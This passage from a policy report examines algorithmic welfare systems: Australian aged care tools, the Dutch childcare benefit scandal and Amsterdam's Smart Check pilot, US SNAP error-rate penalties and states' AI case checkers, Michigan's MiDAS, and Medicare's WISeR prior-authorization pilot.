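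The Ombudsman recommended a law letting officials replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. A review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year.

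A bill proposed by opposition senator Anne Ruston would go further, letting assessors vary the tool's results and giving everyone assessed since November 2025 the right to a reassessment, according to HelloCare (2026). According to the petition, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the lower house. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reports that in November the Senate committee also called for an override and a review of what older people pay towards their care.

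In February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The comparison is only partly fair, because Robodebt accused people of owing money and had no basis in law, whereas the aged care rules are part of the legislation. That legal basis makes the aged care system harder to challenge in one respect. Tribunal members could strike down a Robodebt debt because the law required better evidence, but an older person has no similar argument if the tool processed their answers correctly, even when the result is plainly wrong for them.

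### Disability budgets may be next

The Medical Republic's *Computers still decide who gets care* reported in 2026 that the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for Australians with disabilities, also planned to use computer-guided tools to generate a person's budget after a needs assessment. Critics call this "robo-planning".

The government is also trying to slow the scheme's spending. Its May 2026 budget forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years from the whole package of cuts, of which the planning tools are at most a part. In August, SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reported that a bill keeping most of the cuts was about to pass with opposition support. As with Robodebt, the government budgeted the savings first, but this time it asked Parliament to change the law before making the cuts, so critics could argue against them in public.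 They warned that the replacement services the states were meant to provide might not be ready in time.

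## The Netherlands: fraud risk scores, a failed attempt at a fair one, and proactive benefits

Unlike Indiana and Robodebt, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learned risk score to choose which parents to investigate. It then demanded that many of them repay far more than they could have been overpaid. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021. Amsterdam tried to build a fraud model that would treat people fairly, but gave up after a live trial. Parliament is now working on a law that would let agencies use the records they hold to find people who are missing out on benefits.

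### How the model picked families

The Netherlands has paid working parents a childcare benefit since 2005. The tax authority paid most of a family's childcare bill in advance and worked out later what the family was due. In 2013 it adopted a "risk classification model", which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines. The model learned from past correct and incorrect applications, and scored new applications and renewals by how likely they were to contain errors. It kept learning, so the scoring could change without a programmer rewriting it. The officials who checked the high-scoring files couldn't see what had produced the score.

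One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it got higher scores. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) calls this racial profiling and also describes a "discriminatory loop". The loop can start even if everyone behaves the same. Suppose two groups of 1,000 families each make mistakes 10% of the time, but officials check 400 families in one group and 100 in the other. They find 40 mistakes in the first and 10 in the second. A model that counts unchecked files as correct will estimate that the first group makes mistakes four times as often, and will flag even more of its files for checking.

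Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that in 2014 the odds of the model selecting a person of foreign descent were 8.39 times those for other recipients. In 2018 they were 5.74 times as high. If the model selected 1% of other recipients, a ratio of 8.39 would mean that it selected about 8% of those of foreign descent. The citizenship question can't explain all of this difference, because many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens. Descent is also correlated with income and the amount a family claims, and the ratios don't separate these influences.

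### Why a missing signature could cost everything

Once the model had selected a family, the authority suspended the family's benefit and asked for more evidence. Parents who asked which document was missing or wrong often got no answer, much like the Indiana claimants whose letters said only "failure to cooperate". According to Amnesty, the problem could be that the childcare contract lacked a signature, or that the parents had paid their share of the bill late or not in full.

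The authority read the law to mean that a parent who had not met every condition had no right to any of the year's benefit and had to pay it all back. Suppose a family's childcare costs €20,000 a year. The benefit covers 90%, or €18,000, and the parents owe the other €2,000 but pay only €1,900. Based on the €19,900 actually paid, the family is due €17,910, so it has received €90 too much. Under the authority's reading, it would have to repay the full €18,000.

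A family could owe such a debt for several years at once, and the authority wanted it repaid immediately in a lump sum. When Van Nispen (2024) presented the report of the parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy that he chaired, he began by quoting Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a mother whom the authority had told to repay €125,000. Some families lost their homes because they could no longer pay the rent or mortgage. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019.

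Officials used the model to choose which families to check, and the repayment rule determined how much harm a check could do. Under the same rule, checking families at random would also have ruined people, though the harm would have been spread more evenly. Even a perfectly accurate model would have done great damage, because it would have found the families with a missing signature.

### Fraud work that had to pay for itself

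Dutch politicians had been tightening the rules on benefit fraud since the 1980s and 1990s. Pressure to do more rose sharply in 2013, when journalists showed that gangs were bringing Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register at an address, claim benefits and leave. The tax authority set up a team called CAF to pursue organised fraud, and the team often treated all the customers of a suspect childcare agency as suspects. According to Equinet, the odds ratio for people of foreign descent in CAF cases was about 16 in 2014, twice the model's.

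*Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of the House of Representatives' parliamentary inquiry, blamed "ill-advised budget cuts, coercive financial frameworks and perverse incentives" for the hardening of fraud policy. Agencies that had lost staff to cuts could justify enforcement with a "business case" that compared the money they expected to recover with the cost. According to Amnesty, fraud detection at the tax authority had to bring in enough money to cover its costs, whether or not the accusations were right.

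Robodebt had a savings target to meet, while the Dutch authority had to finance its own investigators. Combined with the all-or-nothing rule, this requirement gave the people closest to the decisions a powerful incentive not to ask whether a debt was fair. In the example above, a fair calculation brings in €90, which would not pay for an hour or two of an investigator's time, while the harsh one brings in €18,000.

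In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote an internal memo warning that it had wronged parents in one CAF case and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it.

### Compensation

Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of compensating the parents. The state has recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims, and each gets at least €30,000. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that the budget is heading towards €12 billion and that she hopes to finish by the end of 2027. The budget works out at up to €300,000 per recognised parent, but it also covers payments to children and former partners, debts to private lenders and the cost of running the scheme.

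Many parents are still waiting. Those whose losses exceed the fixed sum can claim more through the government or through a foundation that Princess Laurentien helped to set up. In September 2026 the foundation was settling about 300 claims a month, less than half the minimum of 675 needed to meet the 2027 deadline, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Parents were waiting 180 days before anyone started on their claim, according to an MP's written questions to the government, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026).

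The finance ministry also wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to seven people involved in the assessments who spoke to the newspaper NRC (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). At €30,000 each, that comes to at least €600 million in compensation. Senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for the real victims. The ministry will not ask for the money back, which would have been hard to do after the state spent years demanding full repayment over trivial errors.

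The cost may still rise. In November 2026 the district court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of one victim, and three MPs asked the government what the ruling meant for the wider scheme (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

### SyRI

Parents could not find out how the childcare model had scored them. Similar secrecy also led to the end of SyRI (short for "system risk indication"), which linked records from many agencies and flagged addresses where fraud seemed likely. Staatsblad's *Besluit van 1 september 2014 tot wijziging van het Besluit SUWI* (2014) gave SyRI a legal basis, and the authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life, mainly because nobody outside the government could check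 how the system reached its results. The court did not forbid agencies to link data to fight fraud.

The articles on SyRI stayed in the law for years afterwards. They will lapse the day after the official gazette publishes the new law on outreach, according to Officiële bekendmakingen's *Nota van wijziging* (2026).

### Smart Check, the model meant to be fair

Amsterdam pays social assistance, the last-resort benefit for people with hardly any income or savings. A caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records and sometimes visit the applicant's home. In more than half of these investigations the city found nothing wrong, according to joint reporting by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, republished by 1619 Education. That is a better record than the hypothetical fraud score in the first section would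 have, but the city still investigates many blameless people while they wait for money.

The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening from caseworkers. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and be right more often, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year. Trouw stresses that this time AI was supposed to serve citizens.

Smart Check's design avoided many of the childcare model's faults. The city described it in the national public register of algorithms on Overheid.nl. It used 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses, and left out nationality, gender and age. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff could see what had raised a score. It labelled each application as worth investigating or not, and a member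 of the enforcement staff then checked the label.

The training data were weaker because they came from past investigations, which had mostly covered applications that a caseworker had found suspicious. The city therefore knew how often those suspicions had been mistaken, but not how many faulty applications its staff had let through.

Tests on past cases showed that the first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, and men more often than women. Leaving out nationality had not prevented the bias against people with a migration background, probably because some of the remaining inputs correlate with nationality.

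The team responded by reweighting the training data. The usual method gives some past cases more influence than others, so that problems are equally common in each group. Suppose the files hold 1,000 people from each of two groups, with problems in 300 files from group A and 200 from group B. If each problem file counts as 0.83 of a file in group A and 1.25 in group B, both groups have a weighted total of about 250. Weighting the other files in the same way keeps each group's total at 1,000. The weighted data then no longer link problems to membership of a group, or to anything that merely stands in for it.

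Reweighting largely removed the measured bias on the old files. But it can't show what investigators would have found in cases they never investigated, and it balances only the groups that someone thought to balance, in the proportions of the old data.

From April to July 2023 the city ran Smart Check on live applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women too often. The journalists' project summary, Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025), reports that the bias against women remained. A trial this short yields small numbers for each group, so part of the reversal may be chance.

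The comparison with caseworkers was just as damaging. The city had wanted fewer investigations but got more, and the applications the model flagged were hardly more likely to contain a real problem than those caseworkers picked. The city dropped the project in late November 2023. According to another copy of the investigation on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, it later gave reporters several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants. The tax authority, by contrast, had told parents and journalists almost nothing.

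### Was it worth trying?

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, had been excited about the model's potential to make the system more efficient and less biased. He argues that caseworkers already choose whom to investigate, often wrongly, and that their hunches, unlike a model, can't be inspected or reweighted. That is a fair point. Abandoning Smart Check did not improve the caseworkers' judgment, and their suspicions had shaped the data that skewed the model.

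Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, saw "very fundamental [and] unfixable problems" in using the model on real people. The city's Participation Council, whose members include welfare recipients and their advocates, was the biggest critic. It worried about how the project would affect people in precarious positions, and Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, said they had distrusted the project from the start. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) correctly credits the council with valuable input on the design and use of the model, but omits that the council did not want it and that the city went ahead anyway.

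Their distrust is probably typical. The Max Planck Society's summary of research on AI in welfare decisions, *Automatically disadvantaged?*, reports that people who don't receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI, even when researchers pay them to guess accurately. A right of appeal raised trust only slightly. Officials who expect safeguards to reassure claimants are probably making the same mistake.

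The pilot tested one model, with limited data, in one city, so it does not prove that a fair fraud model is impossible. But Amsterdam followed most of the standard advice on responsible AI, and the live trial still revealed problems that the tests on past cases had missed. Without the trial, the city could have believed that it had solved the problem of bias.

### Using the same data to find people who miss out

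The Dutch Labour Inspectorate estimated in 2021 that about 35% of households entitled to social assistance did not receive it. Agencies hold records that would help them find many of these people, but have had little legal room to use them. People normally have to apply first, and authorities usually have no explicit power to approach them before they do, as the Council of State noted in advice published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025).

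The Proactive Services Act would let municipalities, the UWV (which pays unemployment and disability benefits) and the SVB (which pays state pensions and child benefit) match data to find people who may qualify for support, contact them and help them apply. A government leaflet on Officiële bekendmakingen gives the example of Eline, 28, who learns from a letter about her disability benefit that she may not have to pay municipal taxes.

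The lower house passed the bill on 29 September 2026, according to *Kamer stemt in met Wet proactieve dienstverlening* (Enneking, 2026). It then needed the Senate's approval, and agencies will have to adapt their systems before they can make much use of it.

The bill allows outreach but doesn't require it. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2026), the record of a committee debate that September, the MP Don Ceder worried that towns already active against poverty would use the power and others would not. He proposed requiring agencies to use it or explain why they could not. Another MP, Ceulemans, replied that whether a town spends money on finding claimants is a political choice. The bill also won't give anyone a benefit automatically. The ministry thinks automatic benefits would first require simpler rules, common definitions and better data. People will still have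 to respond to a letter and apply, and most of the people sent letters in Pennsylvania's food aid experiment did not complete those steps.

Funding has already been a problem. In the spring of 2026 the social affairs ministry ran into a budget setback and dropped the funds it had set aside for outreach on social assistance (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, *Financiering proactieve dienstverlening en plenaire behandeling wetsvoorstel*, 2026). By September the government had found money again, but Ceder pointed out that it came from the budget for a benefit for families with children. He also cited research showing that the social benefits of reaching people who miss out far exceed the costs. But the costs fall on this year's budget, and every letter that leads to a claim adds to spending.

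### The privacy objection

Social assistance depends on savings as well as income, so an agency that can't see people's savings will write to many who don't qualify. According to the same ministry memo, the tax authority already shares data on assets with benefit agencies for enforcement. The ministry saw no technical or financial obstacle to sharing the data for outreach too, but Dutch law provided no basis for it.

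An amendment published by the Tweede Kamer (2026) proposed a legal basis for using tax data on income and assets in outreach. Enneking reports that the bill as passed lets municipalities exchange information with the tax authority.

The recent childcare scandal gives the Dutch good reason to worry about privacy. The Dutch Data Protection Authority had criticised the law that governs data sharing between these agencies, and in a note published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the ministry accepted that the law's loosely worded provisions gave citizens too little legal certainty. In the committee debate, the MP Schenk pointed to a recent theft of half a million documents from the municipality of Epe. In *Motie van het lid Schenk* (Schenk, 2026), he asked that municipalities receive only a signal that someone may qualify, without the tax data behind it. That would reduce the risk without limiting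 outreach much, since a letter needs only a name and an address.

Data collected to help people could later be used to investigate them. The government's bill bans this and lets people object to the use of their data. The far-right PVV wanted to remove the ban. Its MP Edgar Mulder argued in *Gewijzigd amendement van het lid Edgar Mulder* (2026) that the law should not force the government to ignore concrete signs of abuse. The minister advised against the change because outreach and enforcement have different purposes, according to 1848.nl's *Appreciatie amendement van het lid Edgar Mulder ter vervanging van nr. 37* (2026). He also had a practical reason to keep the ban, since people who suspect that a friendly letter could lead to an investigation will opt out or throw it away. Families harmed by the childcare scandal have more reason than most to do so.

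Results on take-up will not be available until agencies can use the new powers. The government's original bill did not require an evaluation, and MPs from two parties proposed an amendment to add one.

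## United States food aid: AI case checks under a new penalty for payment errors

The Dutch tax authority's fraud work had to pay for itself. US states have a different financial motive under a 2025 law, which will make them pay part of the cost of SNAP food aid if they make too many payment errors. Wrongly refusing someone does not count as a payment error. At least four states have since bought AI that looks for mistakes in SNAP cases, or set aside money for it. One of them, Michigan, earlier ran an automated system that falsely accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud.

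### What the states will owe

SNAP paid $95.8 billion to 42.4 million people in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, according to *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank. The federal government has so far paid for all the benefits, while the states run the programme and share its administrative costs.

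Before the new law, the federal government penalized states whose error rates exceeded the national average two years running. Oregon's penalties came to $10–16 million a year, according to the Oregon Department of Human Services. In *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) estimate that the new law's penalty could cost Oregon about $250 million in fiscal 2029. They work at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a left-leaning think tank that wants Congress to repeal the new penalty.

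President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on 4 July 2025. From October 2027, the law will tie each state's share of SNAP benefit costs to its payment error rate, roughly the percentage of its SNAP spending paid in the wrong amount.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

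A state's payment error rate normally determines what it pays three years later, so the rate for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, will apply to fiscal 2030. For fiscal 2028, the first year of the penalty, a state can instead choose between its 2025 and 2026 rates. For fiscal 2029 it must use its 2026 rate.

States with very high error rates get extra time. A rate above 13.33% in 2025 delays the first bill until fiscal 2029, and a rate above 13.33% in 2026 delays it until fiscal 2030. Corinth notes that Congress reportedly added this exception to win the votes of Alaska's senators, whose state had an error rate of 23%.

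The exception has produced some perverse results. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% in 2024 to 6.86% in 2025, more than any other state, and may owe roughly $100 million for fiscal 2028. It would have owed nothing if its rate hadn't fallen. Florida's rate fell from 15.13% to 12.97%, so it faces a bill of about $900 million. But WLRN's *Increasing SNAP error rates could be good news for Florida (really)* (2026) reports that the state's unofficial rate for fiscal 2026 had risen to 14.49%, on data through March. If the final figure stays above 13.33%, Florida will pay nothing until October 2029. A state can't safely aim for a rate that high, because deliberately paying wrong amounts is illegal and a rate just under 13.33% would cost it 15% of benefits for two years.

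Bergh and Rosenbaum calculate that, at 2025 error rates, 35 states would have to pay a total of about $9 billion in fiscal 2028, including $1.9 billion from California.

The law also cuts money that states could use to prevent errors. The federal share of administrative costs fell from 50% to 25% in October 2026, a loss of $2.6 billion a year at 2023 spending levels. New caseworkers often need a year or more to master SNAP's rules, and states must also check new Medicaid work requirements under the same law.

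### How the error rate works

Each month a state's auditors take a random sample of households on SNAP and work out what each should have received. They add up the mistakes, divide the total by the benefits paid, and federal auditors recheck some of the cases:

payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) ÷ total benefits paid

Mistakes of $58 a month or less don't count if the household was eligible. The error rate adds underpayments to overpayments rather than subtracting them. The Food Research & Action Center, an anti-hunger group, gives the example of a state that issues $10 million in benefits in a month (FRAC, 2026). It pays $200,000 to ineligible households, overpays eligible ones by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000. Its error rate is 6%, although its net overspending is only 4%. If its rate were 6% for the whole year, the state would owe 5% of its benefits, or $500,000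 out of every $10 million, but it would owe nothing at 5.9%.

The national payment error rate in 2025 was 10.62%, with 9.28 points from overpayment and 1.33 from underpayment, so states overpaid by roughly $8.9 billion. Most of the overpayment was not fraud. According to Bergh and Rosenbaum, state agencies' mistakes accounted for more than half of the money overpaid in 2023. Families usually have to repay it even when the agency made the mistake, which is a good reason to reduce errors.

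Supporters of the rule also have a reasonable argument about incentives. Previously, when a state spent money on accuracy, most of the savings went to the federal government. In *Chairman Boozman Statement on SNAP Error Rate*, John Boozman, the Republican who chairs the Senate Agriculture Committee, said the reforms were meant to bring accountability for "significant mismanagement".

The measure is a crude basis for bills of this size. Kansas DCF, the state's welfare department, reported that its rate for fiscal 2026 stood at 6.13%, which would mean a bill of $20.6 million. Its auditors review about 92 cases a month, or some 1,100 a year. If the average benefit is $300 a month, those cases represent about $330,000, and the 0.13% above the 6% threshold is about $430. One or two households' mistakes could therefore determine whether Kansas owes $20.6 million or nothing.

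Corinth also points out that underpaying a household raises a state's error rate more than overpaying it by the same amount. If a household is due $300 and gets $400, the error is 25% of what the state paid. If it gets $200, the error is 50%. The difference is smaller across a whole state's caseload, but in a state with a 10% error rate, underpaying a household by $100 still raises the rate as much as overpaying it by $122. Overpaying by up to $58 even lowers the rate slightly compared with paying the correct amount. The formula therefore gives states a reason to err towards overpaying people already on SNAP.

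### Wrongful refusals

The formula does not count wrongful refusals. Suppose a family is due $300 a month. If the state pays it $360, auditors who sample the case record a $60 error. If the state wrongly refuses the family, they record no payment error. Wrongful refusals and terminations go into a separate measure, the Case and Procedural Error Rate, and Bergh and Rosenbaum note that states face no comparable penalty for doing badly on it.

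Food-policy groups think the penalty encourages states to turn eligible people away. Bergh and Rosenbaum argue that some states have tried to reduce errors partly by making SNAP harder to get. FRAC adds that the error rate does not count barriers to access or slow processing.

Corinth agrees that refusals don't count as errors, but he shows that a state doesn't necessarily gain by refusing people. The error rate is an average, so enrolling a household lowers it whenever the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate.

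Suppose a state pays 1,000 households $300 each and makes $30,000 of errors, a rate of 10%. If it enrols 100 retired couples with steady pensions, who are each due $500 with an expected error of $10 (2%), errors rise to $31,000 and benefits to $350,000, so the rate falls to 8.9%. If it instead enrols 100 people with irregular work, who are each due $200 with an expected error of $50 (25%), the rate rises to 10.9%. Everyone in both groups is entitled to SNAP, but the state has a reason to enrol the couples and avoid the workers.

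The two sides are therefore mostly talking about different people. Corinth is right that a state trying to reduce its error rate should want to keep households whose circumstances are easy to check, including some very poor ones entitled to large benefits. He suggests that states might look for such people. CBPP's concern applies to households whose income is hard to determine, including workers with changing earnings, the kind of people Robodebt's averaging misjudged. The pressure against these households also increases as a state's error rate falls. A household with an expected error of 8% lowers the rate of a state at 10% but raises the rate of a state at 6%.

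There are two more reasons to doubt that the rule will lead to much outreach. Looking for eligible people costs administrative money, which the law has cut. And from October 2027, a state in the top band will pay 15% of every benefit, accurate or not, which is $540 a year for a household getting $300 a month. This gives states a reason to want fewer households on SNAP, though Corinth is unsure how much it will affect their decisions, because the federal government will still pay at least 85%.

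### Did the rule cause the fall in enrolment?

Between June 2025 and April 2026, the number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9%, although unemployment rose from 4.1% to 4.3%. CBPP (2026) calls it the steepest drop in decades. The number fell in every state except Alaska, and in Arizona it fell by 50%.

Corinth tested whether the new penalty explains the fall in SNAP enrolment. Because of the exception for high error rates, some states had much more to gain than others from cutting their 2026 rate, so he sorted the 50 states and the District of Columbia into three groups by their 2024 rates. If the penalty was driving people off SNAP, enrolment should have fallen most in the states with the most to gain.

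| Error rate in fiscal 2024 | States (including D.C.) | Incentive to cut the 2026 rate | Average change in households on SNAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 8 | Weak: no bill expected until fiscal 2029 | −7.0% |
| 6% to 13.33% | 33 | Strong: the 2026 rate could set two years' bills | −10.3% (−9.0% without Arizona) |
| Above 13.33% | 10 | None: staying high avoids a bill | −7.2% |

The averages differ modestly in the expected direction. He then compared the groups month by month from January 2023, allowing for fixed differences between states and for nationwide changes. The gaps after July 2025 were not statistically significant, and the gap between states with strong incentives and those with low error rates nearly disappeared when he left out Arizona. When he gave larger states more weight, the states with the least incentive to cut errors had, if anything, the largest falls. Adjusting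 for unemployment, disaster aid and the share of recipients who were noncitizens didn't change the conclusion.

Corinth states most of the study's limits himself. States don't get their error rates at random, and the comparison can't detect an effect common to all states. The second limit is serious because every state will face the rule by fiscal 2030, and the rule will then use error rates from fiscal 2027, so even a state with a temporary exemption had reason to tighten its checks in 2026.

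States also had to guess which group they would be in, since the government did not publish the 2025 rates until June 2026. Five of the ten states above 13.33% in 2024 were below it in 2025, including Florida, where enrolment fell by 21%. Corinth got similar results after sorting the states by their 2025 rates, which partly answers this objection. But officials could not have relied on an exemption they might lose.

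The fall in enrolment has other plausible causes. The law extended SNAP's work requirements to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents of older children, and ended eligibility for some refugees and asylum seekers. Scripps News' *Trump-backed SNAP changes lead to sharp cuts in food assistance* (2026) attributes the decline to the work rules, stricter eligibility checks and administrative backlogs. Enrolment was already falling modestly before the law passed. Corinth's results are evidence against the claim that states cut enrolment in proportion to the penalty they faced, but they don't show whether the rule made states in general more cautious.

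Critics worry most about Arizona. The state tried to cut its error rate below 6% by asking applicants for more documents and checking incomes more often, and Corinth thinks these steps may have contributed to its fall in enrolment. That fall has also reduced the amount Arizona might owe. A 15% share of benefit costs would have been $293 million at 2025 benefit levels, but Bergh and Rosenbaum, using data from the first half of fiscal 2026, put it at about $200 million.

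Many other states have added checks. In a survey that Corinth cites, 74% of the 39 states that replied had revised their interviews and added more probing questions. Indiana's experience suggests that such steps can remove many people who qualify.

### The tools that states bought

Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that the law has helped push states towards AI and that advocates see little evidence of safeguards. The four states below are among those that have bought or budgeted for tools to reduce SNAP errors.

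| State | Error rate, fiscal 2025 | Estimated bill, fiscal 2028 | Tool | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 9.89% | $300 million | AI case reader | Not reported separately |
| Nevada | 6.22% | $50 million | SAS risk scores | About $1 million |
| West Virginia | 6.69% | $30 million | SAS risk scores | Nearly $900,000 |
| Florida | 12.97% | $900 million | Machine-learning contract | $4 million budgeted |

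Michigan's tool, MiCARA (Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant), uses AI and fixed rules to look for errors and inconsistencies before a caseworker approves a case, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. It runs on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI models, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Other software reads documents such as pay stubs and enters the figures. This should help with some of the causes of error that the state's health department (MDHHS) lists in *SNAP Payment Error Rate*, including miscalculated income and data entry mistakes.

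The case reader is part of a larger effort to lower Michigan's SNAP payment error rate. McClallen (2026) obtained the state's spending plan for *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*. The plan includes $12 million for IT, $10 million for staff and overtime, and $6 million for the consultancy McKinsey. McClallen's outlet belongs to the free-market Mackinac Center. Michigan can justify spending a lot because its worst-case bill is $481 million, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan set to lose millions under Trump SNAP reforms*.

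In March 2026 David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators that the tool had read 17,500 cases in three months. He said it had caught more than $150,000 of potential errors in "about 1,500" reads, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

It isn't clear how the two figures fit together. If the $150,000 came from all 17,500 reads, with errors in about 1,500 of them, the tool found about $9 per read. If the 1,500 were a separate batch, it found about $100 per read.

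Michigan pays out roughly $3 billion a year in SNAP benefits, so it would have to remove about $120 million of errors to get its payment error rate below 6%. If we generously assume that each error found would otherwise have recurred every month for a year, 17,500 reads a quarter would prevent about $7 million of errors a year at $9 found per read. At $100 per read, they would prevent about $84 million, which is most of the reduction Michigan needs.

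Nevada has a smaller gap to close, needing to cut its error rate by just over 0.22 points to get below 6%. Its tool, SAS Payment Integrity for Food Assistance, is a machine-learned risk score. According to SAS, which sells the tool, it scores Nevada's SNAP cases each month so that staff can start with those where an error is most likely and involves the most money. In the first two months, caseworkers using it identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments. Over a year that would be about $1.6 million, or 0.16% of Nevada's roughly $1 billion in benefits, which would close much of the gap. Spending $1 million is easy to justify to avoid a $50 million bill.

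SAS gives no figure for underpayments found. Nevada told reporters that the tool had not caused wrongful denials or delays, but neither SAS nor the state seems to have published how often the tool's flags are wrong.

These scores should be right more often when used to find errors than when used to find fraud. If one case in ten contains an error, the imaginary score from the first section would be right about 47% of the time instead of 14%. Officials lose this advantage if they treat errors and fraud as the same thing. Knezek told the senators that Michigan's tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud", although most payment errors are honest mistakes.

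Ranking cases by the money at risk also affects who gets checked. Knezek said that one- and two-person households account for the most errors, but larger households have the largest errors in dollars. A tool like Nevada's will tend to send staff to bigger families, even if they are no more likely to have made a mistake.

State staff could use a risk score to correct a household's income figure, which lowers the household's expected error and, by Corinth's logic, makes it worth keeping. They could also demand more proof from everyone with a high score until some give up. Both would lower the payment error rate, so a state would have to watch its denial measure as well to tell which was happening.

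West Virginia has bought the same SAS software and expects it to be fully working by early 2027. News From The States' *14K West Virginians have lost food assistance* (2026) puts the state's likely bill at about $27 million.

Florida's legislature gave its welfare department until 1 September 2026 to buy a tool that uses machine learning to find and correct wrong decisions. The budget text, quoted in a letter from seven members of Congress (Office of Rep. Frost, 2026), requires the vendor to help cut the error rate "to a level that eliminates the state share of liability". According to Garcia's *Florida may hire an AI vendor*, that means below 6%, less than half the current rate. The passage sets no target for wrongful refusals. The members of Congress asked what proof of accuracy the state would require, how people would oversee the AI and how recipients could appeal. With a September deadline,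 the tool could barely affect Florida's 2026 error rate, so any benefit will mostly show up in the state's bills from October 2029.

### MiDAS, Michigan's earlier system

Michigan has more reason than most states to be cautious about automation because of how its unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, from 2013 to 2015. According to Route Fifty, the system flagged any discrepancy in a person's records, however minor, as fraud and gave the person ten days to respond. It also averaged claimants' income, as Robodebt would do two years later, which created discrepancies of its own. MiDAS matched data and applied a harsh fixed rule, and nothing in that description suggests it used machine learning.

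MiDAS accused about 40,000 people in its first two years, and the agency demanded roughly five times what it had paid them. People could get a human to look at their case only by appealing to an administrative law judge. According to the law professor Michele Gilman, even that did little good, because no one could explain how the system had reached its result.

The state's Auditor General later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and concluded that 93% of them, about 20,500, did not involve fraud.

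More than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy because they couldn't pay. In 2024, about a decade after the accusations, the state finalised a $20 million settlement covering about 3,000 people, or about $6,700 each before any legal costs.

MiCARA should do less harm because it checks a case before any money goes out, it doesn't impose fines, and the health department says a caseworker makes every decision. But a wrong flag could still delay a family's food aid or lead to a refusal, and state officials have not disclosed how often the tool flags a case by mistake.

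In its July 2026 letter *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications*, the ACLU of Michigan asked for test results, contracts, figures on denials and any evidence of accuracy for applicants with limited English. Federal rules require states to get approval before they use machine learning to assess SNAP benefits, and the group asked whether Michigan had done so. It also asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output. A caseworker with a long queue who sees only a flag may simply ask for more documents, which could leave the family with as little idea of what is wrong as the claimants in Indiana had.

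## Medicare: paying AI companies a share of the spending they avert

The new SNAP penalty gives states an indirect reason to turn people away, but in a Medicare pilot that began in January 2026, the US government pays private companies directly for refusals. The companies use AI to review requests for certain treatments, and when a refusal stands, they earn up to a quarter of what Medicare would have spent.

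Medicare insures Americans aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Some members choose private plans, known as Medicare Advantage, and the rest have traditional Medicare, which the government runs. Private plans often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. Traditional Medicare has rarely required it. According to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*, less than 1% of traditional Medicare's 2023 spending on Part B, which covers doctors and outpatient care, needed such approval.

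The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), extends prior authorization to 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington through 2031. The services include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. About 207,500 people in these states received one of the services in 2024, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research group.

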